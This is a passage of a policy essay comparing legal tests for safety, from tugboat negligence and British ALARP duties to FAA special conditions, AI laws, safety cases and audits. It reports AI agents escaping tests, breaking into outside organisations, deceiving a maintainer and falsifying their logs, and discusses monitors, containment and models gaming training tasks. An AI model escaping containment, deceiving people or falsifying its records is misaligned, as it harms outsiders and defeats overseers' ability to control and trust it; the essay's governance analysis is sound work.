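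The strongest objection, that rules could freeze designs, applies mainly to detailed design rules. A capsule on top of a rocket and a plane released from a carrier aircraft can fail in different ways, so a detailed rule written for one might be useless or harmful for the other. One official asked RAND, "How do you regulate something that does not exist yet?" Several interviewees thought the FAA could reasonably begin with broad requirements for fire suppression and emergency exits and let each company decide how to meet them. The FAA said it planned to write rules of this kind.

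Companies also argued that they had a strong incentive to keep customers alive. They surely did, but Ligor and colleagues found no evidence of how much safety that incentive produces. It did not prevent the SpaceShipTwo crash, although the people at risk were the builder's own pilots.

American courts impose a duty of care on companies that sell dangerous sports, and a signed waiver does not always protect a negligent company. Decades of lawsuits have in effect produced safety rules for ski slopes and motocross tracks. Spaceflight has had too few injured customers for that to happen. This weakens the comparison some interviewees made between space passengers and skydivers or rock climbers, who accept obvious dangers without a federal regulator.

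Congress sided with the industry in December 2024, when it extended the ban to 2028 in a defence bill. Unlike the 2015 extension, this one required no new reports. The FAA had set up its rule-making committee in April 2023 and given it 18 months to advise on matters including how safe the flights should be. By May 2025 the agency had not published the committee's report.

A learning period should at least produce lessons that others can use. The law did poorly at this, because Congress gave companies time to learn but did not require them to record or share what they learned. According to the FAA, companies did not want to share safety reports because they lacked the legal protection that airlines have for such data, worried about putting off investors, and could end up helping competitors with lessons they had paid for themselves. Some knowledge did spread when engineers changed jobs.

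### What a usable readiness test needs

Once a practice is ready, turning it into a rule is legally simple. An American agency can cite a published standard in its regulations, which gives the standard the force of law. Federal car safety rules incorporate many standards this way. But people may then have to buy the standard from its publisher to find out what the law requires.

The hard part is deciding when to turn voluntary practices into rules, and the spaceflight case suggests five requirements. The first is a measure defined clearly enough that two officials could agree on the result, such as the share of aborted flights that companies report to the FAA within 30 days. "The extent to which industry members share safety data" is too vague to meet this requirement.

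Legislators also need to set a target before they see the results. Suppose Congress had decided in 2004 that the FAA should start work on a rule once companies had flown 30 missions with people on board. Companies reached that number by October 2022, and nobody could have argued over whether it was enough. The number would have been somewhat arbitrary, but people can openly criticise and change a poor target. If the indicator is vague, each side can claim that the evidence supports its position.

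The target should not depend on something the companies control. If rules begin only when an industry has agreed on standards, companies can postpone the rules by not agreeing. Legislators can give companies a reason to agree by announcing that the regulator will write its own requirements if the industry has no adequate standard by a set date.

The regulator must also be able to see the data. RAND described one compromise in which Congress would extend the ban but let the FAA make rules for collecting safety information. This would have limited companies' design freedom relatively little and given the next reviewers better evidence than interviews. It would also have answered part of the objection that the FAA lacked expertise, since its staff would have learned from the reports.

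Finally, the law needs to set a fixed review date and state what happens if the evidence is missing. The spaceflight ban always had an end date, but Congress could move it without explaining what the extra years were for. Congress cannot bind a later Congress, but it could require a published review before any extension and make each extension depend on companies having supplied their data.

Even a well-designed test cannot determine how many deaths per thousand flights are tolerable. That is a political question, and the FAA was only beginning to ask it in 2023.

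### Europe's late standards for high-risk AI

American legislators have considered a learning period for AI too. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. Spaceflight is a weak precedent for a ban that broad. Congress suspended only the rules protecting the people on board, who had agreed to the risk, and kept the rules that protect everyone else. With AI, many of the people at risk are outsiders, like the maintainer an agent tried to deceive during the UK AI Security Institute's test.

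The EU, by contrast, started with legal duties and a deadline. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or mark exams. General-purpose models have separate duties and a voluntary code. Most of the high-risk duties were to apply from August 2026. They are broad, requiring for example an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and technical standards were supposed to supply the detail. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to have met the duty the standard covers, but it may comply in another way.

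In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline. In November 2025, with most of the standards unfinished, the Commission proposed to postpone the duties until it could confirm that standards or similar guidance were available, but no later than December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the latest date would be August 2028. The European Parliament and the member states' governments preferred to have the duties start on those two dates regardless of whether the standards were ready.

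The case for delay was reasonable. Without standards, a small company might spend heavily on lawyers and still not know whether its hiring software complied, and an inspector would have little to check the software against. Boiler inspections under the American steamboat law of 1838 also lacked standards.

The Commission's original proposal only partly met the first requirement of a readiness test. Anyone can check whether a standard has been published, but publication shows only that a committee agreed on it, not that it makes hiring software fairer or more accurate. The proposal would also have tied the start of the duties to the work of committees that include people from the companies concerned, which is a problem even if nobody stalls on purpose. Fixed dates are better because a late standard no longer delays the duties automatically, but legislators who have moved a date once can move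 it again, as Congress did with spaceflight.

The EU also had an alternative to waiting. The act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies do not finish the standards in time, much like the fallback that would have improved the spaceflight law. Officials might have written worse specifications than the experts, but these could have covered a few urgent duties until the standards were ready.

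Postponement may do the most damage by delaying access to data. One of the delayed duties is to design high-risk systems so that they automatically log what they do. Those logs could help measure how often a hiring system makes errors and whether the new standards reduce them. A legislature facing the same problem could start with record-keeping, even in a rough format, and postpone the duties that depend on an agreed level of accuracy. It would then have a year or two of evidence for setting that level by the time the later deadline came.

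The same test can show which frontier AI practices are nearly ready to become rules. After their incidents in the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute decided to monitor tests of capable agents in real time. A regulator could measure the share of such tests that have live monitoring and how long staff take to stop an agent that attacks an outsider. It could require monitoring of every test within six months, demand the logs, and review the time limit for stopping an agent after a year. A rule on how much help a model may give to someone planning a cyberattack would be much harder to write, because developers have not agreed on how to measure that help or how much is too much.

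## How courts and regulators judge precautions when no settled practice exists

A technology can hurt people long before its makers agree on how to measure the danger. A judge or an inspector may then have no accepted standard for deciding whether a company took enough care. American negligence law, British workplace law and aviation law each offer a way to decide. The newest AI laws rely on phrases such as "state of the art" and "best practices". These tests differ mainly in who decides, and in whether that person can conclude that a whole industry is doing too little.

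### Two tugs without working radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight in fair weather. The next day a gale caught them off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. Radio broadcasts had forecast stronger winds, but the only radios on board belonged to the crew and did not work. The owners of the coal sued the barges, and the owner of the barges sued the tugs.

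The tugs' best defence was that most tugs on the coast had no proper radio either, since only one company equipped its tugs with them. A federal appeals court still upheld the claims against the tugs in *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932). In the passage on custom, included in Whitney's abridgement for economics students, *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. An industry therefore could not set its own test, and "courts must in the end say what is required".

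This principle was broader than the case needed, because Hand also found that tug owners had "no custom at all" about radios, since some had them and some did not. He thought a court could then conclude that the owners with radios were right and the others "too slack". In 1972 a federal court in Ohio read Hand's opinion narrowly, as allowing judges to override an industry's custom only when later technology shows the custom to be negligent. But other American courts were still quoting the Second Circuit's broader wording in 1999 and 2000.

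The evidence against the tugs was unusually clear. A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable. Four other tows had received the morning forecast or a similar one, and all four sheltered behind the breakwater, so the court could see what a better-informed master would probably have done.

### Weighing the burden against the expected harm

Judge Learned Hand expressed the test for negligence as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. A defendant who omits a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so in practice B should be compared with the reduction in expected harm.

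Suppose an AI developer tests agents that can hack, and live monitoring of the tests would cost $300,000 a year. Without monitoring, there is a 5 per cent chance each year that agents break into another company's systems and do $20 million of damage, an expected loss of $1 million. Monitoring would lower the chance to 1 per cent and the expected loss to $200,000. Because it would save $800,000 a year, more than it costs, a developer that leaves it out is negligent. If the chance without monitoring were only 1 per cent, and monitoring still prevented four-fifths of the expected loss, it would save only $160,000 a year, and the developer could reasonably do without it.

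The answer changes at a probability of just under 2 per cent a year, and nobody could have measured the risk that precisely before the first break-in. A developer would need about 150 years of testing without an incident to rule out a 2 per cent annual risk, by the rule of three. A court hears the case after the harm has happened and may overestimate how likely it looked beforehand.

The uncertainty is far greater for a catastrophe. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 in 1 million chance of happening each year, the formula justifies spending up to $1 million a year to prevent it. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it justifies up to $100 million. No test of practical length could show a court which probability was right.

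If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July 2026 break-in, it would have some evidence similar to that used against the tugs. OpenAI had left its monitors switched off during these tests, much as the tugs carried radios that did not work. OpenAI could reply that it has since improved the monitors, and that the earlier versions might not have caught the agents in time.

Most victims would have much less evidence. Someone who loses money to a hacker would have to show that the hacker used a particular model and that the missing precaution would have stopped the attack. The developer could argue that the hacker would have got the same help from another model.

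Negligence law also provides no remedy for near misses. The volunteer who refused an agent's malicious code during the UK AI Security Institute's July test suffered no loss that a court could compensate, although a less alert person might have accepted the code. Courts are slow, too. More than four years passed between the gale off New Jersey and Hand's ruling, and an AI developer may replace its models several times in that period.

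Kolt, a legal scholar who writes about rare and extreme harms from AI, adds that developers are unlikely to pay for all the harm they cause, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives them too little reason to prevent it. He recommends that regulators give extra weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits, which Hand's formula does not do.

The tug case was also easy because the missing device already existed and worked. If no developer has an effective safeguard, a victim has to argue that the company should not have released the model at all. Courts are usually more willing to ask whether a defendant skipped a particular precaution than whether it should have given up a line of business.

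### Britain's "reasonably practicable" duty

British employers have to justify their precautions before anyone is hurt. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires them to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Specialists say the risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal had already explained "reasonably practicable" in 1949 in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. An owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

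*ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance for new staff at Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, illustrates this with two extremes. Spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees would obviously be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not.

Because of this bias towards safety, the British test can produce a different result from Hand's formula on the same facts. In the lower-risk version of the monitoring example, the developer would pay $300,000 to avoid $160,000 of expected harm. It could refuse under Hand's formula, but in Britain it would have to show that a cost of almost twice the benefit was grossly disproportionate, and it might well fail. HSE has no formula for what counts as "gross", though it expects companies to accept a higher ratio of cost to benefit when the risk is greater.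 It does not consider whether a particular company can afford the precaution.

Inspectors seldom need to calculate any of this. They usually compare a company's measures with "good practice", HSE's term for standards it has recognised as satisfying the law. These may come from official codes, published standards or an industry's well-established habits. HSE reserves "best practice" for standards above the legal minimum.

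In its principles for judging risk, HSE warns inspectors that "a universal practice in the industry may not necessarily be good practice". Hand took a similar view, but HSE is more cautious than he was about precautions that only a few companies take. Because some owners had radios, Hand inferred that the rest were too lax, whereas HSE tells inspectors not to enforce a higher standard until the agency has evaluated it. This protects companies from having to copy every expensive experiment by a competitor. In a fast-moving industry, though, a valuable safeguard could go unenforced for years while HSE evaluated it.

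For a new technology there may be no recognised good practice. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* says that when existing practice does not fully cover a serious hazard, a company should review how accidents could happen, follow whatever existing practice is relevant, and look for anything else that would reduce the risk. The company should then adopt each further measure that is reasonably practicable. Where many people could die at once, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments about the probability of failure. This is sensible given the limits of testing, because a developer could not excuse weak containment by calculating that the chance of escape was one in a million.

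A developer testing hacking agents could borrow many precautions from ordinary computer security, such as cutting the test machines off from the internet. Working from first principles, it might also add live monitoring and check that every task has a solution. Checking the tasks would probably cost little. But HSE expects companies to consider only harm that is reasonably foreseeable, and before July 2026 few developers would have thought of an impossible task as a hazard, so the duty probably wouldn't have led them to check for one.

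A risk can also be as low as reasonably practicable and still be very high. HSE's broader framework, published in 2001, therefore treats a risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public as generally unacceptable, whatever the benefits. HSE confirmed in a June 2025 notice that it is reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the framework's principles. Applying such a limit to frontier AI would require a credible estimate of the risk, and existing forecasts differ enormously.

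Another difficulty in using the duty to stop a dangerous project is that HSE accepts it cannot reject a design that a business needs to achieve its essential purpose. HSE could then only insist that the business reduce the design's risks. HSE expects such cases to be rare, but a company whose purpose is to build ever more capable AI would have an obvious reason to claim that its case was one of them.

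### Aircraft that the rules did not anticipate

A manufacturer must satisfy the FAA before putting a new airliner into service, even if the aircraft has a feature that the agency's rules do not cover. For such a feature, the FAA writes a special condition, a regulation that applies only to that design. Federal regulations require special conditions to provide a level of safety "equivalent to that established in the regulations" (eCFR).

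In 2016, the FAA proposed special conditions for a small Cessna business jet that Cranfield Aerospace wanted to fit with winglets and an active system to relieve the load on the wings. The FAA did so because its existing rules had no adequate standards for a structure whose safety depended partly on a system that might fail. The modified jets went into service, but in 2019 American and European regulators grounded them after reports that the system had malfunctioned in flight. Owners could fly again once they had fitted further modifications. Writing a special condition makes a regulator study a new feature closely, but the regulator has to write it before there is much service experience.

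The FAA can also approve an aircraft that breaks one of its rules if other features make up for it. The manufacturer must certify that these features provide an equivalent level of safety, and under the U.S. Code the head of the FAA has to agree. If an aircraft is so unconventional that no set of rules fits, the agency can combine suitable rules for other types and add its own criteria, as it has done for electric air taxis that take off vertically. The FAA can also refuse to certify a design that meets every specific rule if some feature makes it unsafe.

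British aviation rules also cover familiar designs that prove more dangerous than regulators thought. The Civil Aviation Authority's *21.B.75 Special conditions* requires the regulator to impose special conditions when experience with similar products, or a newly identified hazard, shows that its standards are inadequate.

American aviation rules tie some permissions to measured reliability in service. A twin-engined airliner over an ocean may be hours from a runway when one engine fails. If the FAA has approved an aircraft type to fly up to two hours from an airport, the manufacturer must help operators keep the type's worldwide average at or below one engine shutdown per 20,000 engine-hours. The limit is one per 50,000 for flights up to three hours from an airport and, with minor exceptions, one per 100,000 for flights that go farther. Manufacturers normally report the figures every month.

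This is much closer to a usable readiness test than anything in the American spaceflight law. An AI regulator could copy it by letting agents work unsupervised for an hour at first, then for a day once the measured rate of unauthorised actions had fallen below a published limit. As with engines, the limit would be useful only for failures frequent enough to measure.

The larger difficulty is choosing what a new AI system should be equivalent to. Decades of flying have established a level of safety for airliners that most passengers accept. Regulators can at least compare a driverless car with human drivers. But an agent that runs a company's network for a week has no obvious counterpart. A regulator could compare it with the previous model, but perhaps nobody has shown that model was safe. A human employee might be a fair comparison for ordinary mistakes, but not for an attack on another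 company by 700 copies of the agent working together.

### "State of the art" and "best practices" in AI laws

The EU's AI Act requires more of developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable models. They must assess and mitigate those risks and evaluate their models with methods "reflecting the state of the art". In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. The code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond best practice, so the commitment as written cannot be met merely by matching competitors.

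Signatories to the code set their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable and judge whether each model meets them, but the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, require more safeguards and restrict a model's sale. Companies can challenge the Commission's fines in the EU's courts. The code also allows a form of equivalent safety, in which a developer can skip outside evaluations of a new model if it shows that the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

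California gives its officials much less to decide. SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework that describes how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". No official approves the framework or decides whether those practices are good enough. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to publish its framework, misleads the public about catastrophic risks or breaks its own commitments.

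The law therefore requires disclosure and also makes a company's promises enforceable. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer can be fined for falling short of ambitious promises but complies if it keeps modest ones.

New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have prohibited the release of a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", so a court could have applied reasoning like Hand's before anyone was hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the text close to California's. The act is due to take effect in January 2027, so there is no record yet to judge it by.

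California has a serious reason for its approach, because a state would struggle to enforce an adequate level of safety that nobody could measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned to advise on regulation, notes that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. It recommends policies that would generate more evidence and proposes the principle "trust but verify". But the law would then rely on trusting developers unless state officials did the verifying.

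The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues suggests that this part is still underdeveloped. The study is mainly a guide to carrying out SB 53 and does not measure how much safer the law has made anyone. A year after the law passed, the researchers still discuss which companies such a policy should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They think California needs better ways to evaluate models.

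California may also find it hard to hire independent experts, because the state and the companies it oversees seem to recruit from the same small group. One member of the study's writing group has since moved to Anthropic and another to the state's emergency office, and one of the study's advisers has joined OpenAI. All three finished their work on the study before moving, so the moves are no reason to dismiss it.

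The break-in at Hugging Face was an early test of SB 53. The state interpreted the law's reporting duty as not covering the incident, but the attorney general opened an investigation and can still examine under the law whether OpenAI followed its framework. The law provides no remedy if the framework itself was too weak.

### The EU's planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. In October, its AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The request to OpenAI concerns an incident involving Hugging Face, and the one to Anthropic concerns a Claude model that got onto the internet during testing and broke into the systems of three other organisations.

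*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each company had volunteered some documents before then, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Under security, the office asked whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. That question is about whether a precaution works, which California's officials have no power to rule on.

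Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the companies requests and was assessing their replies. So four months after gaining its powers, it had not yet ruled on whether either company's precautions were adequate. If it finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

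The companies may argue that the AI Act does not apply, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but several legal experts doubted that the act reaches that far. The act excludes testing a model before release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. OpenAI intended its test to be closed, and the act's drafters probably never considered whether a closed test becomes a real-world one when the agents escape.

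If the doubters are right, the Commission could judge how well a developer protects its customers but not how well it contains a model during testing, when the worst known failures of 2026 occurred. Legislators could fix that by extending the duties to any test in which a model could reach outsiders.

### Who could reject a whole industry's practice

Suppose that in June 2026 every leading developer was testing hacking agents without live monitoring, and no standard required such monitoring. The table shows who could have found that practice inadequate if each legal test had applied to AI developers.

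| Test | Who decides | Could they have required monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | A court | Only in effect, by awarding damages after a break-in that monitoring would have prevented |
| Reasonably practicable | HSE, and ultimately a court | Yes, in advance, unless the developer showed that the cost was grossly disproportionate |
| Special conditions and equivalent safety | The FAA | Yes, before approval, if it had an accepted level of safety to aim for |
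| EU "state of the art" duties | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts | Probably, if monitoring was part of the state of the art and the law covered the tests |
| California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | The developer, with officials enforcing its promises | No, unless the developer's own framework promised it |

The British duty looks like the most useful model for frontier AI, because an inspector can reject a common practice before anyone is hurt and the company has to justify leaving a precaution out. Applying it to AI would require inspectors who understand the technology well enough to suggest something better. HSE also built up its recognised practices over decades of discussion with industries that changed much more slowly than AI does.

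California's law could still make the other tests stronger. If one developer's published framework describes live monitoring, someone harmed by another developer can use it to show that the precaution was available, as the barge owner did with the few tugs that had radios. But lawyers may anticipate this and advise developers to keep their frameworks vague, so officials would have to insist on detail.

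An industry can fail by ignoring a precaution that works or by having none that works well enough. Most of these tests are better at catching the first failure. If every developer used the best containment available and agents still escaped, a "state of the art" clause alone would give a regulator little to object to. HSE could still apply its outer limit for risk, if it could estimate the risk. The FAA could refuse approval without an estimate, because a manufacturer must show that an aircraft is safe before it can fly, even if nobody in the industry knows how to do that yet.

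## Safety cases, independent audits and government approval

An AI regulator has no accepted list of safeguards to check, but it can ask a developer to argue that a system is safe, send outside experts to examine the safeguards, or withhold approval until the evidence is good enough. Other industries use all three methods, often together. By late 2026 AI developers were trying out safety cases and audits, and American politicians and companies had proposed several kinds of regulator.

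### The parts of a safety case

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Someone therefore has to specify how much risk is acceptable and what the system will be used for. Safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power, as *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* points out.

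Suppose a developer wants to sell a model for writing software, and a reviewer worries that criminals could use the model to break into hospital networks. A very short safety case might look like this.

| Part | What the developer writes | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Selling the model will not noticeably help criminals break into hospital networks | The three steps below |
| Step 1 | The model would be of little help unless it could carry out a break-in itself | Advice from hospital security staff |
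| Step 2 | The model could not do so in tests | It failed all 60 attempts on a simulated hospital network |
| Step 3 | Criminals will not get better results from the model than the testers did | Nothing (this is the untested assumption) |

The 60 failures are evidence, although by the rule of three they are compatible with a success rate of up to 5 per cent. But even 6,000 failures would not support the conclusion if step 3 were false. Criminals may have more time or skill than the testers. A reviewer who spots this gap can ask the developer to hire a second team with ten times the budget to see whether it does better. If the second team breaks in, the developer has to add a safeguard or withdraw the claim. The reviewer might also question step 1, because a model that can't finish a break-in could still help with part of one.

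A reviewer can do all this without a rulebook. The developer chooses the argument, and the reviewer looks for its weakest step and asks for better evidence. The reviewer needs to know the technology well enough to notice what is missing.

The chance of a mistake in a safety case can matter more than the risk it calculates. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that its reasoning contains a serious error, and if it does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in 91,000, eleven times the stated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possible error, so looking for errors is a better way to reduce it than refining the original estimate.

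*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and consider using them to assess compliance with future regulation.

### OpenAI's guidelines for frontier training

On 28 September 2026, two months after it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI published guidelines for training its most capable models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such frontier training run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and described the guidelines as a first attempt.

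Most AI safety reviews happen shortly before a model's release. Moving them to training is sensible, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing.

The Chinese journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety guidelines for AI training") that the documents have to cover how the developer trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. Under the first heading, developers should find and repair training tasks that a model could score well on by cheating. They should also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. They should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run should pause automatically.

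A colleague outside the author's role then writes a "dissent report", identifying flaws in the argument and separately estimating the risk, and the training team has to answer it. The reviewers include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can stop the run. Auditors should have enough access to check the documents, and after a serious incident the company should publish what it found.

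Several of these rules respond directly to the summer's failures. OpenAI had left monitors switched off, and agents had falsified some of their logs. But everyone with a veto is an OpenAI executive, who would be deciding whether to delay the company's most valuable product. A veto also does not set a limit on how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI said it was still putting the guidelines into practice, so in late September there was no record of anyone using a veto.

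### The Nimrod and the search for reassurance

Critics of safety cases often say that the people who write them look for support for a conclusion they have already reached. The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire in flight over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, explained in a speech that fuel had leaked and met an exposed hot pipe (*Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, 2013).

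The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before the loss. The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser, according to extracts from the inquiry's report in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. According to London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The inquiry called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

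The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the safety case as a documentary exercise when it should have been analytical. The design flaws had been in the aircraft for decades. Thirty years of flying was real service experience, but a fairly small fleet, like Concorde's, can fly for a long time before a rare hazard becomes apparent.

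AI developers face the same temptation. A company that has released ten models without a disaster may assume the eleventh is safe, and it will probably have announced a release date before anyone finishes the safety case.

Haddon-Cave (2017) listed other faults in the military's system, including long and obscurely worded documents, routine outsourcing to industry and too little input from the people who operated the aircraft. His inquiry recommended calling the documents "Risk Cases". The new name would usefully remind authors that their job is to find what could kill someone, but it is a weak remedy by itself because a team that wants a reassuring answer can still write a reassuring risk case.

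OpenAI's dissent report will probably help more, because it gives one person the job of proving the author wrong. Developers could strengthen it by writing down before the tests begin which results would defeat the argument. In the hospital example, the developer might commit to dropping its claim if an outside team succeeded even once.

Dissenters also have to feel safe. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its work on safety cases. Korbak, Wang and Balesni said in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what the rules were. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Even if that is right, an employee who believes the letter may write a milder dissent report.

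### What an auditor would be allowed to see

Auditors from outside the company have less to fear from its managers. Few people outside a developer can currently check its safety claims, because much of the evidence is confidential. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed a system in which auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

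Auditors would examine the whole company, including models that it uses only internally. Depending on the audit, they could see a model's internal workings, how the company trained it, how the company divided up its computing power, and records of how managers made safety decisions. They could also interview staff. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

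Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit warrants. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions are mostly limited to one particular system. At AAL-2, auditors receive more confidential information, must assess risks across the company, and rely less on its word. At AAL-4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced ones. They say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

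The levels are valuable because "independently audited" could otherwise mean almost anything. But they measure how much to trust the auditor's findings, not how safe the company is, and an auditor could be very confident that a developer's containment was poor.

An audit also goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A major release or a serious incident would trigger a new review. This would be much better than an annual certificate, given how much OpenAI's models changed in a few months.

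### Following a practice and showing that it works

If a rule requires live monitoring during every test of a hacking agent, an auditor might check compliance by confirming from the logs of 500 tests that the monitor was on each time. To find out whether the monitor works, the auditor would have to stage harmless simulated break-ins, count how many the monitor caught, and measure how fast staff responded.

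If the monitor caught 190 of 200 staged break-ins, the auditor could report a 95 per cent detection rate. Even if it caught all 200, its true miss rate could be as high as 1.5 per cent, and real break-ins may differ from the staged ones. To test OpenAI's improved monitors properly, an auditor could use incidents the company had not seen when it improved them.

Compliance checks are cheaper and easier to defend, so auditors may drift towards them. Haddon-Cave criticised the Nimrod system for, among other things, "audits of process only". Brundage and colleagues try to prevent this by letting auditors choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. That helps, but if an auditor measures a detection rate of 95 per cent, somebody still has to decide whether that is enough.

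The voluntary agreement that AI companies made at the White House in September does not settle this. It commits them to external audits, internal controls and board supervision. In a strongly critical opinion piece, *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, Steinbock (2026) objects that the agreement cannot be enforced effectively. The auditors may also start work before the companies' minimum standards are in place.

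If auditors adopt a fixed test, companies will learn to do well on it. One response is to keep the questions secret. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared public and private tests in a simulated market of six AI developers and 51 groups of customers. On most of the tests, secrecy narrowed the gap between a model's score and how well it satisfied users, but on a few it widened the gap. The researchers built the simulation to generate hypotheses, so it is weak evidence about real auditors, but it suggests that a secret test can also reward companies for the wrong improvements.

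### Who pays the auditor

An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had this conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the companies that issued securities paid for the ratings. Dave and colleagues note that AI evaluators may face it too, if they take payment from the developers they assess or sell them other services. A group of outside evaluators has proposed minimum conditions for independence, which cover access to models, payment that depends on the outcome, and when an evaluator should step aside.

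Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and would require a waiting period before anyone moves between auditing and industry. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for an easy auditor. The proposal also includes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would resemble the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business from it. This conflict of interest is a reason to want the oversight body, which would restrain those organisations too.

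A dispute between OpenAI and Apollo Research shows that control over access can matter as much as payment. In November, OpenAI chose Apollo as one of four organisations to work inside the company. Six Apollo evaluators were to spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own safety rules. OpenAI had promised access to selected models, training data and monitoring records, and time with its researchers. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, then complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training".

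OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, said this mischaracterised the access that the company meant to give at first, and that discussions were continuing. The programme was less than a month old, so OpenAI may still provide more access. But if Meinke's description is accurate, the assessment would fall well short of AAL-2, which requires a view of the whole company. In a voluntary audit, an evaluator who is refused access can only complain publicly or leave.

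### Why approval works for medicines

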